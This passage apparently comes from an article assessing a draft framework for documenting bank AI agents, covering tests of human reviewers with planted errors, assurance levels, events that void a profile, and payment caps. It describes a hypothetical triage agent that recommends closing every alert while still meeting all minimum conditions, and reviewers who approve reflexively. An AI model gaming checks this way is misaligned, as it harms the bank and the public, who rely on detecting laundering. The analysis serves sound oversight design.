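If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, the interval runs from about 67% to 89%. The bank can reasonably claim that they catch at least two-thirds of errors like the planted ones, but not 80%, or even 75%. To claim 75%, it would need a result such as 240 out of 300, which gives an interval of 75% to 84%.

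If the agent makes 200 such errors a year, reviewers who catch 89% will approve about 22 of them, and reviewers who catch 67% will approve 66. A cautious bank would use the lower catch rate for d in the formula for compliance failures.

The total can also hide a weakness. If 25 of the planted errors were mismatched figures and 25 were omissions, the reviewers might have caught every mismatched figure but only 15 of the omissions. Their catch rate for omissions would then be 60%, with an interval of 41% to 77%. The FCA's credit experiment suggests that such a gap is likely, so the bank should report the catch rate for each kind of error separately.

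The draft sets no catch rate that reviewers must reach to keep an agent at T2. Hsu and colleagues say the thresholds still need testing in the field, and ask whether these tests predict how people respond to unusual cases in real work. They also call for labour protections and safeguards against using the results to punish people. That seems right, because poor results may mean the bank gave its reviewers too little time.

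### A profile for an agent that triages alerts

The draft's appendix contains a sample profile for an agent that handles money-laundering alerts. In shortened form, it looks like this:

| Part of the profile | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Autonomy | T2, with an analyst approving every outcome |
| Domain | Alerts on retail customers about structuring or the rapid movement of funds |
| Permitted | Read case data, analyse it, draft a narrative, recommend an outcome |
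| Prohibited | Close a case, file a report, freeze an account, contact the customer or a third party, share customer data outside the case |
| Controls | Analyst approval, read-only access to customer data, a record that preserves the evidence |
| Minimum conditions | No attempt at a prohibited closure, filing or customer contact; no invented facts in a narrative; reliable recognition of cases outside the domain; verified handling of customer data |
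| Not covered | Trade-based laundering, terrorist financing, sanctions evasion, complex shell companies, other jurisdictions |
| Valid for | One month, or until a material change |

If a customer deposits $9,500 in cash on four days in a row, the agent may collect the records and recommend a report. If the money then goes through a chain of shell companies, the case is outside the agent's domain, and the agent should stop or pass the case on.

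If human reviewers approved the agent's work reflexively, the agent would no longer fit this profile. It would not be T2, and it would in effect be closing cases, which the profile prohibits.

The draft's minimum conditions, or floors, are pass-or-fail tests that good results elsewhere can't offset. The ban on invented facts is sensible, because an investigator who trusts a false narrative may send it to the authorities. But no floor limits how many suspicious alerts the agent may miss. An agent that recommended closing every alert in its domain, much like the script that closes everything, could still meet all four conditions.

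Tests at the higher assurance levels would probably reveal such an agent, since they also measure whether it does its task correctly. A bank that adopts the sample profile should still add a minimum standard, for example that the agent must escalate at least 95% of known suspicious alerts planted in its queue. The bank needs this as well as the test of reviewers, because even a careful analyst will struggle with an agent that recommends closing every alert, and an analyst who approves every recommendation adds nothing to a good agent.

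### Three levels of assurance

A profile also shows how good its evidence is. At Level 1, the firm compiles the profile from its own documents and settings without running the agent, and a named owner signs it. At Level 2, the firm tests the agent in its own environment. At Level 3, a qualified independent assessor runs the same tests. A separate mark shows that an independent assessor has also tested the agent in a shared environment with hidden scenarios, which allows comparison between firms.

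Each axis gets its own level, and the headline level is the lowest of the four:

headline level = min(autonomy, domain, actions, controls)

If an outside assessor has verified an agent's domain, actions and controls, but the bank has only asserted that people review its work, the first three are at Level 3 and human review is at Level 1. The headline is Level 1, the lowest of the four, rather than their average of 2.5. This stops a bank from using strong evidence about its software to make up for weak evidence about its reviewers. But even at Level 3, the assessor has to rely on the bank's own approval logs, so the bank needs a log that staff can't alter.

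Tests of the agent itself should include repeated runs. An agent that succeeds on 90% of attempts is almost certain to succeed at least once in ten runs, but has only a 35% chance of succeeding in all ten. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* finds a substantial gap of this kind in every model it covers. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which provides the draft's reliability measures, tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Newer models may be more reliable, but a bank can't infer that from their higher accuracy scores.

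### What makes a profile void

A profile lapses after a set period, or earlier if something important changes. Events that ordinarily void it include:

- a move into a new operating domain
- permission for a more consequential class of action
- the removal of a critical control
- a new owner
- new routes by which agents can delegate to one another
- a change to the model or surrounding software that could alter the behaviour the firm tested

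The last item could often void profiles. If a supplier releases a new model in the second week of the month, the bank has to suspend the triage agent's profile and retest the agent. This would deal with unannounced supplier updates of the kind Han warns about, if the bank learns of them.

Retesting costs money because it takes reviewers' time. At ten minutes each, 50 planted proposals take about eight hours to review. A bank that ran this test every month for 100 agents would need about 833 hours of review a month, plus the time needed to write realistic errors.

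Hsu and colleagues offer a partial answer for banks whose staff build many agents on one internal platform. BNY, for example, reports that 20,000 employees are building agents on its platform, Eliza. Such a bank could have an outside assessor verify the platform's limits once, and each agent's profile could then refer to that result. But the platform's profile covers only containment, so it doesn't show whether each team's reviewers are paying attention. A flaw in the platform would also invalidate every profile that depends on it.

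### Can an agent be safer without a human fallback?

Hsu and colleagues argue that a well-designed T4 agent may be safer than a T3 agent whose human fallback is unreliable, but they present no data on this. The research on complacency supports their doubts about the human fallback. A T3 agent also has to know when it needs help, and the Princeton evaluation found no consistent improvement in agents' ability to tell which tasks they would fail.

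A hypothetical example shows where T4's advantage could come from. An agent that pays suppliers receives 100 fraudulent requests a year and recognises 80 of them as unusual in each design.

| Design | Frauds paid | Largest loss on each | Largest total loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T3, where a person stops 50 of the 80 | 50 | $10,000 | $500,000 |
| T3 with a lower payment cap | 50 | $2,000 | $100,000 |
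| T4 with the same cap, where software holds all 80 | 20 | $2,000 | $40,000 |

Most of the improvement comes from the payment cap, which the bank could add without removing the person. The remaining $60,000 comes from holding every unusual payment instead of asking someone who often releases it. But the software will also hold some genuine payments, and a supplier may go unpaid until somebody deals with the payment.

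The argument therefore works best where stopping the agent does little harm and software can cap the loss, which is true of many payments but much less so of compliance work. An agent that stops halfway through a capital return may cause the bank to miss its deadline. If it stops on a money-laundering alert, the only safe option is to leave the alert open for a person to review, so the bank still needs a reliable human reviewer. If the agent closes an alert by mistake, a payment cap does not limit the harm from the launderer.

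*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* is more cautious about agents that run without human involvement. It suggests that developing them may be justified if tests show that human intervention makes the results worse, or if they work in a closed environment where their actions can't affect the outside world. A bank could check whether a T4 agent meets the first condition by testing it on the same planted errors with and without its reviewers.

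### What the draft leaves unproven

The draft contains no results from real deployments. Hsu and colleagues plan to first check whether two institutions describe the same agent in the same words. Banks would then produce Level 1 profiles and later test their own agents. One sign of success at that stage would be findings that surprise the bank, such as a control that exists in its documents but not in the running system. Hsu and colleagues would stop after the Level 1 stage if the profiles proved too expensive or didn't help anyone make decisions.

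Most early profiles would be self-reported. A bank has an incentive to describe its reviewers as attentive, and at Level 1 nobody tests whether they are. Independent testing would help, but the draft leaves open who would qualify as an assessor and how to handle conflicts of interest. Shared tests need realistic environments and agreed correct answers, which MLCommons says are too expensive for any single firm or agency to build efficiently. It proposes that neutral bodies like itself spread the cost. MLCommons is a non-profit, but many of its members are technology companies that sell AI products, so banks should ask who controls the tests.

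No regulator requires a profile. It is meant to begin filling the gap left by SR 26-2. The OCC's November framework for examiners, published after the draft, covers similar topics. It begins with the actions a bank permits an agent to take, and one of its six pillars, "assurance", concerns evidence that controls continue to work. A profile could supply some of that evidence. But the framework sets no supervisory expectations, as Morrison Foerster notes, so an examiner probably couldn't criticise a bank for lacking a profile.

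The draft defines reliability mainly as staying within bounds, which is its most serious limitation for compliance work because an agent can stay within bounds and still be wrong. The agent that gives modified mortgages the wrong risk weight works in its assigned domain, uses only permitted tools and waits for approval before anyone files the return. It would also score perfectly for consistency, because it makes the same mistake on every run.
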